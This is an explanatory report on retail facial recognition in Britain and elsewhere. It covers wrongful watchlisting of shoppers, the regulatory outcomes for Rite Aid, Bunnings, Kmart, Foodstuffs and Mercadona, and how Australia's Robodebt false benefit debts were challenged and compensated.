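When staff order a shopper out of a British shop after a facial recognition alert, she usually has no arrest or charge to contest. She has to complain to the companies involved, often without knowing whether the software, the staff or the watchlist was wrong. Her complaint is likely to concern Facewatch, which more than 125 UK retailers use, according to Tech Times' *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026).

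Retailers say they need facial recognition to protect staff as well as stock. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, puts abuse and violence against shop workers at 1,600 incidents a day, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands*. The supermarket Sainsbury's had Facewatch in 55 stores in July 2026 and planned to install it in up to 150 more before Christmas (Retail Gazette, *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*, 2026).

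### How a face gets onto the watchlist

Facewatch set out its process in a privacy notice, Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, which in April 2025 described these steps:

1. A shop reports an incident, with a witness statement explaining why it believes an offence took place and why it suspects this person. Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so staff can report someone after she has left.
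2. Facewatch reviews the report and adds the face to its database if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. It does not require a conviction.
3. The entry stays for up to 12 months after the person's last recorded incident, or two years if an incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either.
4. When the camera at a participating shop picks up a similar face, a second algorithm checks the match. Facewatch sends an alert if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts considers the faces a match.
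5. Staff compare the alert with the person in front of them and decide what to do. If they press "no match", the alert disappears.

Elsewhere in the notice, Facewatch makes a stronger promise, that a trained employee checks every alert.

Facewatch removes an incident from someone's record after a finding of no crime, a not-guilty verdict or the end of proceedings. But no officer or court will consider the case of a shopper nobody reported to the police, so she has to persuade Facewatch or the shop herself.

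Shops can look up only the incidents they reported, but alerts also reach other companies' shops. In 2022 Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update that the company shared faces with subscribing stores within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A discount store's mistake can therefore get a customer thrown out of another chain's supermarket.

The alert shows staff the stored photographs, a percentage for how certain the match is, the type of offence and any warning about violence. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with criminal histories suggests that the offence type may sway whoever compares the faces, so their comparison is a poor independent check. Guards have good reason to know that someone may be violent, but the percentage would be easier to leave out.

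Shoppers are supposed to learn about the cameras from a sign at the entrance. They don't learn that they are on the watchlist until staff approach them, and staff may not explain even then.

### Three failures

Staff told a woman to leave a Budgens shop, and she was accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, though she hadn't been there for months, according to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*. An accusation like this could come from a false match, staff approaching the wrong customer, or a false watchlist entry.

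An innocent shopper who is falsely matched has no entry of her own to delete. To prevent another false match, Facewatch would have to raise its threshold or replace the stored photograph that resembles her. This may have happened to a woman whom staff searched and threw out of a shop, and who later told her story to BBC Newsnight. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition misidentifies woman as a shoplifter* reports that Facewatch admitted mistaken identity, but that phrase could also mean that staff made the mistake.

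A staff error probably led to Warren Rajah's removal from a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London. An employee looked back and forth between Rajah and a phone, then nodded to her colleagues, who told him to leave. GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* reports that Facewatch later told him he was not in its database. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* reports that Sainsbury's blamed human error, saying its staff had confused him with someone who was in the database.

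Rajah's absence from the database does not prove that explanation, because he would also have been absent if the software had mistaken his face for the listed person's. The picture that set off the alert would show Rajah if the software made the mistake and somebody else if the staff did. But the companies hold that picture, and Facewatch's policy is to keep alerts for no more than seven days unless it expects to need them in legal proceedings.

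Sainsbury's has made similar mistakes since. In August 2026 managers at its East Dulwich store wrongly challenged Matt Arnold as he waited at a self-checkout. Sainsbury's again blamed human error and suspended Facewatch in that store, while Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Staff wrongly removed Oleh Sinkevych from the Canada Water store that October and Monia Indge from the Bromley store in November. Facewatch said its system had correctly flagged the people it was looking for in both cases, so better software would not prevent such mistakes. Sinkevych thought the alerts led staff to stop using their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias.

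News reports also described Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, as wrongly identified by the software, but the cameras had apparently recognised him correctly from a false entry. After Home Bargains, a discount chain, made him leave, he contacted Facewatch, which sent him a photograph and an accusation that he had hidden goods in a bag and stolen them. *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Facewatch later told him he should not have been on its system and deleted his details.

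Byron Long was also on the watchlist by mistake. Staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff stopped him on 29 April 2025 and told him, in front of other customers, that he was a thief. His entry listed him as having stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April. *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reports that he had bought cat treats for £7 and that the shop's footage showed him paying. *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*, on the trade site Biometric Update, suggests that the £75 may relate to another transaction. If so, someone may have linked another customer's theft to Long's face before the software was involved.

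Long's case raises doubts about how Facewatch reviews incidents. The company says it checks every report for evidence of an offence and grounds for suspicion. But when Long asked about checks, its head of incident review replied that the users who submit reports must confirm their accuracy. Facewatch suspended the user responsible. It may still have reviewed the report and missed the error, since a reviewer who sees only the shop's statement and a short clip may not be able to tell that the customer paid. Requiring a till record with each accusation of theft would be a better check, and might also help against deliberate false reports. A former security guard at a shop using Facewatch has said that shops put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026).

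### From the shop window to the regulator

Shoppers usually learn where to complain from a poster. Staff pointed Rajah to one in the shop window and told him to contact Facewatch. Indge scanned a QR code on a similar poster, which took her to Facewatch's website, and then spent several days seeking answers from Facewatch and Sainsbury's.

Facewatch describes itself as the data controller for the watchlist, meaning the body legally responsible for how the information is used. It describes the shop as a controller too when the shop enters and uses data. A shopper therefore has to write to Facewatch about a false entry and to the retailer about how staff treated her. If she doesn't know which of these went wrong, she has to write to both.

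The shopper can send each company a subject access request, asking for the personal data the company holds about her. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* advises doing this by email to leave a record. The companies have a month to reply, and she can then ask them to correct any mistakes.

Facewatch asks for proof of identity first. Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph to learn that he was not on the watchlist. A woman whom Sports Direct staff accused of stealing shoes the year before also had to hand over more personal data to find out what the accusation was, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026). Facewatch has a reasonable case for the check, because without it anyone could obtain accusations against somebody else. It says it deletes the documents after confirming the person's identity.

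Staff could prevent some of these requests by checking the customer against the alert picture again, ideally with help from a colleague who hasn't yet given an opinion. Showing the picture to the customer might be quicker, but it would reveal a suspect's face to a stranger.

Footage can be deleted before the one-month deadline. B&M staff told Long that his footage was due for deletion three days after they confronted him, and he says he could not have proved his innocence without it. As soon as she complains, a shopper should ask the companies to preserve the footage and the alert. She may still not get everything. Big Brother Watch says Long's access request did not produce the incident report against him.

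The companies' responses have varied:

| Shopper and retailer | Failure | What the shopper was offered | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's | Staff approached the wrong person | Apology, £75 voucher | Sainsbury's |
| Ian Clayton, Home Bargains | Innocent person on the watchlist | Deletion of his details | Facewatch said he should not have been listed; Home Bargains declined to comment |
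| Byron Long, B&M | Innocent person on the watchlist | Apology, deletion, £25 voucher, which he refused | B&M; Facewatch suspended the user |
| Oleh Sinkevych, Sainsbury's | Staff approached the wrong person | Apology, £150 voucher, which he refused | Sainsbury's; Facewatch said it shared responsibility |
| Monia Indge, Sainsbury's | Staff approached the wrong person | Apology after ten days, £150 voucher | Sainsbury's; Facewatch said it shared responsibility |

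These sums don't seem to reflect how serious each error was. Long received the smallest offer, although he had been falsely recorded as a thief in a database that many shops share. Even a ten-day wait for a response mattered to Indge, who has terminal cancer and said she had to spend some of her remaining time clearing her name.

A dissatisfied shopper can complain to the ICO. Big Brother Watch had complained on Long's behalf by early September 2025. In February 2026, more than nine months after B&M threw Long out, the ICO confirmed to him that it was seeking information from both companies, according to *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). Sinkevych has also complained to the ICO.

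Going to court is the last option. A shop can generally ask a customer to leave without giving a reason, as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully, so a ban is hard to challenge. A shopper has a better claim if staff called her a thief in front of others or if her data was used unlawfully. But a lawyer could easily cost more than a court would award for one humiliating visit.

### What the figures cannot show

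Facewatch sent shops 516,739 alerts in 2025, or 1,415 a day, up from 252,943 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. It sent 49,372 in October 2025 alone. One person can set off many alerts, and an alert doesn't mean a theft took place. The increase doesn't show that crime doubled, since more cameras and a longer watchlist would also produce more alerts.

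If Facewatch's advertised accuracy of 99.98% is the share of alerts that are correct, about 103 of the alerts in 2025 were false matches. Other readings of the figure give far more. These estimates count only false matches, so they exclude Long, whose face the system matched correctly, and also Rajah, if Sainsbury's is right that its staff made the mistake.

More than 35 wrongly flagged people had contacted Big Brother Watch by June 2025, according to the group's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025). One was Danielle Horan, whom a Home Bargains in Manchester had accused of stealing toilet roll. In May 2026 the group counted 21 over the past year. The two figures may overlap, and the smaller one doesn't mean that errors became rarer. The group campaigns for a ban on the technology in shops and hears only from people who know about the group and want help, so dividing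 its figures by the number of alerts would not give an error rate.

The ICO, which might be expected to have a fuller count, has published little. When asked in February 2026 whether it was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras, it said it did not hold the information (ICO, *IC-471489-C4N9*, 2026). In April it refused a request for details of six months of public complaints about the technology (ICO, *IC-493216-X6D1*, 2026). It also held no internal reports from the previous year on how it handled such complaints (ICO, *IC-493222-R0G4*, 2026). The refusal doesn't show whether there were many complaints or few.

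The evidence of benefits is weak too. Sainsbury's says 90% of the people the system identified did not return to its stores, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Some thieves may have stopped stealing, but others may have gone to a different shop. An innocent person too frightened to come back would also count as a success, and Long has not been back to his B&M.

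Facewatch also cites public support. In a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults that it commissioned, 69.5% backed using facial recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect retail workers, and 67% supported systems that keep only the images of known offenders. Facewatch's watchlist lists people whom shops reasonably suspect of offending, a lower standard than many respondents may have had in mind.

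### Alerts to the police

In July 2026 Facewatch announced that it would also alert police when "the most serious offenders" set off a match. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company planned to launch the service that autumn, with alerts taking four seconds on average. Fisher told SecurityBrief UK that retailers had asked for one system for shop staff, loss prevention teams and the police. Civil liberties groups called the plan a dangerous escalation.

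If police receive an alert within four seconds, shop staff have almost no time to compare it with the customer first. Facewatch called that comparison an important safeguard after Indge's removal. Police would also need to know what evidence the watchlist entry is based on.

Limiting police alerts to the most serious offenders should exclude people accused of minor thefts, if Facewatch applies the limit strictly. A false report of violence would still lead to an alert. Staff who then realise that the customer is innocent will need a way to call off the officers before they reach the shop.

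## What have regulators required of shops that scan faces?

Regulators who investigate facial recognition in shops have mostly asked whether a shop may scan every customer's face. They have said less about what a shop owes a customer it misidentifies. In six cases across five countries, the outcomes for the companies varied widely, but no regulator ordered a payment to a misidentified customer.

| Company | How the case began | What the regulator concluded | Outcome for the company |
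|---|---|---|---|
| Mercadona, Spain (2021) | Press reports of a trial | The scanning was unlawful | €2.52 million fine |
| Facewatch, UK (2023) | An investigation, and a campaign group's complaint | The purpose was legitimate, after changes | No further action |
| Rite Aid, US (2023) | An investigation, after news coverage | Unfair use, which the company disputed | Five-year ban, deletion, conditions on future use |
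| Bunnings, Australia (2024–26) | A consumer group's investigation | The scanning was unlawful, but a tribunal disagreed | Better notice to customers |
| Kmart, Australia (2025) | The same consumer group's investigation | The scanning was unlawful; now under review | An end to the scanning, a public apology and an explanation |
| Foodstuffs North Island, New Zealand (2025) | The regulator monitored a planned trial | The scanning was lawful, given the safeguards | Improvements before any expansion |

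### How Rite Aid's alerts went wrong

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 without telling its customers. According to The Verge Today, the company said it had turned off the cameras after Reuters showed it the findings of an investigation. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against the company and a settlement.

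Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, Progressive Grocer reports. In a statement in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company described a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended before the FTC began to investigate. The FTC said the number of stores was in the hundreds. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whose account was right.

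In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and that its watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Staff took pictures from security footage or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen. The company had standards for lighting, angle and expression but often used pictures that did not meet them. One executive told a supplier that a picture added earlier the same day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The watchlist entry for that picture included an instruction to contact the police.

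The FTC also says that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or measure false alerts during its pilot. The first supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract. The second supplier warned in its alerts that a match was only "probable".

When the software reported a match, staff received both pictures on a phone, usually without the similarity score. Most entries included instructions to approach the person, ask her to leave and call the police if she refused. Staff were told to call out the name on the entry first, which might have exposed some errors, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of times when they had asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry.

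Some entries produced implausible results. One set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Another, from a shop in the Bronx, set off more than 1,000 between May and July 2020, over 99% of them in shops in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the Bronx entry's alerts and marked each of those a "Bad Match", but Rite Aid kept the entry active.

Nobody can work out Rite Aid's overall error rate from these records. The second supplier's software let staff mark bad matches, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The thousands of false alerts they recorded are therefore a minimum count.

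The missing records also make it harder to measure unequal treatment. The FTC's clearest evidence comes from where Rite Aid used facial recognition. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. Shops in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it.

The FTC compared accuracy using similarity scores. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Alerts had low scores significantly more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person on the watchlist had a typically feminine name. This is good evidence of unequal error rates, but it doesn't show how large the gap was. In one incident, staff called the police on a Black woman the software had matched to a picture employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In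 another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

### What the FTC ordered

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete its customers' pictures, within 45 days according to HIPAA Journal, and any models or algorithms derived from them. Winters (2024) explains in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that models are deleted because a business should not keep profiting from software it built with illegally obtained data.

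Other terms would apply if Rite Aid used biometric surveillance again after the ban. The FTC's business guidance and an analysis by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describe these duties:

- Assess the risks in writing, and test the system's accuracy before using it and at least once a year afterwards.
- Enforce standards for the pictures on the watchlist, and train staff every year in how to interpret a match.
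- Tell people in writing when the company adds them to the watchlist, and again when it takes harmful action against them because of a match. The second notice has exceptions for safety and for some security incidents.
- Give people a way to contest their entry, and send a substantive reply to complaints within 30 days.
- Shut the system down if there is reason to believe that its inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm.

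Such a notice would have let Ian Clayton contest his false Facewatch entry before Home Bargains made him leave. Written notice is harder to give when an entry has no name or address, but staff can hand it over when they approach the person.

These duties will probably never help a Rite Aid customer, because the company closed its last shops in October 2025, when the ban had about three years left.

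The FTC's announcement of the terms lists no payment to customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had taken away the agency's usual way of recovering money for consumers, and Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy. Customers themselves can't sue under the FTC Act. A commenter on the agency's blog post about the case described a false accusation at a local Rite Aid and said they wanted to join a class action.

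In its next notable case on the technology, in December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. The company agreed not to misrepresent the software's accuracy. Such orders bind only the company concerned, although the IAPP expected other retailers to treat the Rite Aid terms as guidance. Local rules may add little. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) described facial recognition as virtually unregulated in Washington State.

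### Why Bunnings won and Kmart lost

Australia's two cases began in 2022, when the consumer group CHOICE reported that Kmart, the hardware chain Bunnings and a third retailer were collecting customers' "face prints". According to CHOICE's article *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, the report prompted the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to investigate.

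Bunnings scanned customers' faces in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021, looking for people it considered high-risk. In November 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, found that the company had broken the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists her main findings: customers had not consented to the scanning and did not know about it, staff lacked training, the company lacked a clear policy, and it had collected more information than it needed to deal with crime.

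On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the central finding. Australian law normally requires consent to collect biometric information, but the tribunal held that Bunnings could rely on an exception. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the tribunal cited violence and theft by repeat offenders, the size and layout of the stores, and the axes, screwdrivers and drills sold there. It also credited Bunnings for its data security and for limiting what it kept.

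The tribunal upheld other parts of Kind's decision. The OAIC said on the day of the ruling that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the cameras and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment. iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reports that the company must take reasonable steps to notify customers.

Kind chose not to appeal. She advised retailers to treat the ruling as a case study "rather than a green light". Her office later updated its guidance, and in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, she says each proposed use still has to be assessed separately.

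Kmart, which has the same parent company as Bunnings, used facial recognition against refund fraud. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, describes how the system worked in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022:

1. Cameras took five or six pictures of everyone who entered, and again of everyone who came to the returns counter.
2. The software compared the person at the counter with people who had entered that store, and with a watchlist of suspected refund fraudsters that the stores shared.
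3. If she had no receipt, was on the watchlist or met other criteria, staff could review footage of her arrival and refuse the refund.
4. Staff could then add her to the watchlist themselves.

Being on the watchlist was enough to trigger a review, so a customer whom staff had wrongly suspected once was more likely to be suspected the next time, even if she brought a receipt. Kmart described this process as detecting fraud, but Kind observed that staff were more likely suspecting that fraud might have occurred.

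In August 2025 she ruled that Kmart had broken the law. She thought the system was of limited use, that less intrusive methods were available and that the benefits did not justify scanning everyone, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*. Kmart's parent company, Wesfarmers, said that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28% (iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). The difference suggests a problem at returns counters. But Kmart had switched off the cameras in July 2022, two years before that period began, so their absence may not explain the increase.

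Kind ordered Kmart not to resume the practice, to display an apology for at least 30 days, and to publish an explanation that told people how to complain. She also ordered it to keep its remaining facial recognition data for 12 months after publishing the explanation, then destroy it. This gives customers time to ask for evidence about themselves, whereas Rite Aid's 45-day deadline left little time for that. The apology is addressed to the public at large, so a customer whose honest refund request Kmart refused gets the same apology as one who only bought something.

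The tribunal is reviewing Kmart's case, with hearings due in early 2027. Kmart's position looks weaker than Bunnings' because Kmart scanned faces mainly to stop refund fraud, and it had to store pictures of everyone who entered to check them later at the counter. But Kind decided Kmart's case before the tribunal took a more permissive view of the law in Bunnings' case.

### How many people did Foodstuffs misidentify?

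The supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tried facial recognition in 25 stores between February and September 2024 while New Zealand's privacy commissioner monitored the results. The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), 1,208 of them were confirmed matches. The other 534 may include correct matches that staff were unable to check.

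Estimates of how many customers Foodstuffs misidentified depend on who was counting and what they counted:

- Foodstuffs North Island initially reported one misidentification, and four customers whose identity became clear only after staff had spoken to them.
- Scarlatti, the firm that evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs, found that staff had approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ (2024).
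- The commissioner's full report estimated that the checking process had failed up to 13 times, according to Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes were too unclear to show whether staff had confirmed the match, approached the person, or both.

Sagen, a critic of the trial, adds these together to get 117 potential failures. That is a worst case, because many of the unclear notes probably describe correct matches. But the lower figures depend on the same notes, so nobody can be sure that the number was as low as nine.

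Scarlatti attributed all nine misidentifications to human error. Staff should have caught them, but the software also made an error each time it matched a customer to somebody else. After two harmful misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the software's threshold from 90% to 92.5%, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. It also changed its images, checks and training. Sagen writes that the commissioner blamed one serious misidentification partly on Foodstuffs' failure to check the watchlist for poor pictures before the trial, a problem the FTC had also found at Rite Aid.

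The commissioner, Michael Webster, concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards had reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. The system deleted 99.999% of faces within a minute. Two trained employees had to verify each match, and only authorised staff had access to the system (RNZ (2025)). Webster was less confident about bias, because the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. He said that human checks had to compensate for any remaining bias, including against Māori and Pacific people. That is a lot to expect of shop staff, since people in experiments often accept a lookalike as a match. The trial did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, according to Consumer NZ, so it could not show whether the checks worked equally well for all ethnic groups.

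Scarlatti estimated that the cameras reduced serious harm by 16%, preventing about 100 incidents. Sagen objects that the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, which left the evaluators mostly comparing the same stores before and after. Solomon, a misidentified shopper from Rotorua, told RNZ that harming nine shoppers to prevent 100 incidents was a high rate. She had been suspected of theft and made to justify herself in front of her son, the NZ Herald reports. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages. Webster found that the trial as a whole was lawful but did not decide whether Foodstuffs owed her anything.

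### Lawful scanning and false accusations

In 2020 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona began testing face-scanning cameras in about 40 shops to find people whom courts had banned from them. An innocent person was much less likely to end up on this watchlist than on one based on a guard's suspicions. But the cameras scanned everybody, including children and employees, to find these few people, and Spain's data protection agency found this unlawful. In July 2021 it fined Mercadona €3.15 million, and Mercadona paid the state €2.52 million after a reduction for early payment.

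Facewatch's watchlist, by contrast, relies on shops' accusations. The ICO closed its investigation of the company in March 2023 without a penalty. It concluded that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in preventing and detecting crime, and took account of improvements the company had made or promised. Facewatch was to focus on repeat offenders and significant offences, appoint a data protection officer, and avoid listing vulnerable people.

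Limiting the watchlist to repeat or significant offenders should also protect innocent people, because a single mistaken accusation of petty theft would not be enough to put someone on it. But two years after the ICO's decision, B&M put Byron Long on the list over a single alleged theft, and he had to make his own complaint.

Regulators have practical reasons to concentrate on the scanning system. They can decide whether scanning is lawful from policies and technical documents, and one decision covers every customer. To compensate a misidentified person, they would have to establish what happened to her, who heard the accusation and how it harmed her. That is slow, and some regulators cannot award damages. Kind, Australia's commissioner, can order compensation, but the orders against Kmart included none.

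### Which safeguards would help correct a mistake?

Signs at the entrance and quick deletion of face scans mainly protect customers the system doesn't flag. The best arrangement would delete unmatched faces immediately but keep the record of an alert long enough for the person flagged to contest it, and longer if that person complains.

The Rite Aid terms offer the most help with discovering and contesting an error. With written notice, a person would learn of a false entry before a guard confronted her, or at least learn afterwards why staff had stopped her. The company would have to answer her within 30 days. Neither requirement guarantees a correct answer, so the shop should also have to produce the evidence for the entry and let someone who did not create it decide whether to keep it.

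Better records would help people who never complain. Because Foodstuffs kept unclear notes and Rite Aid didn't record outcomes, neither company could say how often it had accused the wrong person. If staff have to record the result of every alert, the software can suspend an entry after several bad matches and flag it for human review. With such a rule, Rite Aid could have withdrawn the Bronx picture after the first few false alerts, before it set off 1,000.

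## How were false benefit debts in Australia and Michigan undone?

Unlike a shopper turned away by a guard, a person told to repay overpaid benefits can usually appeal to a tribunal or a judge. People in Australia and the US state of Michigan appealed against false debts and won, but both governments kept raising debts in the same way. Neither stopped until lawyers had challenged the method itself in court.

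### How Robodebt turned a correct report into a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink as they go. The tax office's figures cover a whole year or a period of employment. Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared this average with the recipient's reports. If the average was higher, the recipient had to explain the difference. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which approved the latest compensation, if the recipient didn't give enough information, the government treated the average as their income and raised a debt. It could then take the money from their benefits, tax refund or bank account.

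Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and reports this correctly. Under simplified rules, she is entitled to A$550 a fortnight, minus 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. Her income for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Her actual income | The averaged income |
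|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$190 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$360 |

The apparent overpayment comes to A$4,680 over 13 fortnights, although her reports and the tax record are both correct. She can disprove the debt only by showing when she earned the money.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission explains in The Conversation that many people on benefits have uneven earnings, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. The method can also miss real overpayments, because wages that someone hid in a single fortnight look small once they are spread over 26.

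### Tribunal losses, two test cases and a concession

According to Australia's Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and many other rulings rejected the method. The government neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to other people's debts. First-tier rulings were mostly unpublished, so only the people involved in each case learned of the legal flaw. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended training the agency's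 lawyers on when to recommend an appeal and on their duty to give due regard to tribunal decisions.

Victoria Legal Aid then brought two test cases in the Federal Court. The first client, a nurse called Madeleine Masterton, sued early in 2019, but the government dropped her debt before the court could rule on averaging. The second, Deanna Amato, had lost a tax refund to Robodebt. Her lawyers also claimed interest on it, so the government couldn't end the dispute just by returning the money. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared that the demand for payment from her was not valid. The concession made public what the tribunal had been saying in private, that an average was not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

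The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action that same month, seeking money for everyone affected. The firm alleged that the government had known it was acting unlawfully, but the lawyers did not have many of the documents that might have proved this. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million.

### What the Royal Commission found in the files

The missing documents emerged after a new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The commission held 303 hours of hearings and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission's findings, as the Federal Court quotes them, show that the legal problem was known before the scheme began.

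In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan might need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the memo. The Cabinet proposal a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask why the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

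The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. It found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge denied this. The commission also found that officials had used deception to influence a report by the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. It recommended that department heads be legally required to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

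In a sealed chapter of its report, the Robodebt royal commission recommended referring several people for civil action or criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people while the second settlement awaited approval, the Mansfield Courier reports.

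The new documents allowed lawyers to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that particular officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that those officials also knew it was likely to harm people or recklessly disregarded that risk. Justice Beach, who approved the second settlement, thought this claim was stronger for the years after 2017 than for 2015. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", but because the case settled, no trial decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

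### Refunds and two settlements

The court's judgment lists A$112 million in compensation for the first settlement. The New Daily (2023) reports a total ten times as large, A$1.2 billion, because it also counts refunds and cancelled debts. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and not to pursue the remaining A$1 billion or so.

In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement, relying on the commission's documents. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Together, the two settlements could cost A$660 million on top of the refunds. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five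 years.

People can choose a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually:

| What happened to the person | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| The government took money for a debt based on averaging, and the true debt was nothing or less than it took | A$1,750, without further evidence |
| She paid nothing, or the recalculated debt was at least as large as what she paid | A$1,000, if she shows that the false debt caused her a loss |
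| She supplied her own income details after a Robodebt letter, and officials calculated the debt from those | None |
| She developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close, to which a Robodebt materially contributed | None, but she can apply for individual assessment |

An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment than the fixed amounts, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, but it requires evidence. One objector told the court that people in severe hardship had often been unable to afford medical help or keep records. The fixed payments partly address this problem, but they pay the same sum for very different experiences.

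The second settlement also required people to register, which the first had not. Another objector had warned that vulnerable people might not realise they had to. According to SBS, about 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of the 433,000 against whom the government had asserted debts. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, so it pays less when people miss the deadline.

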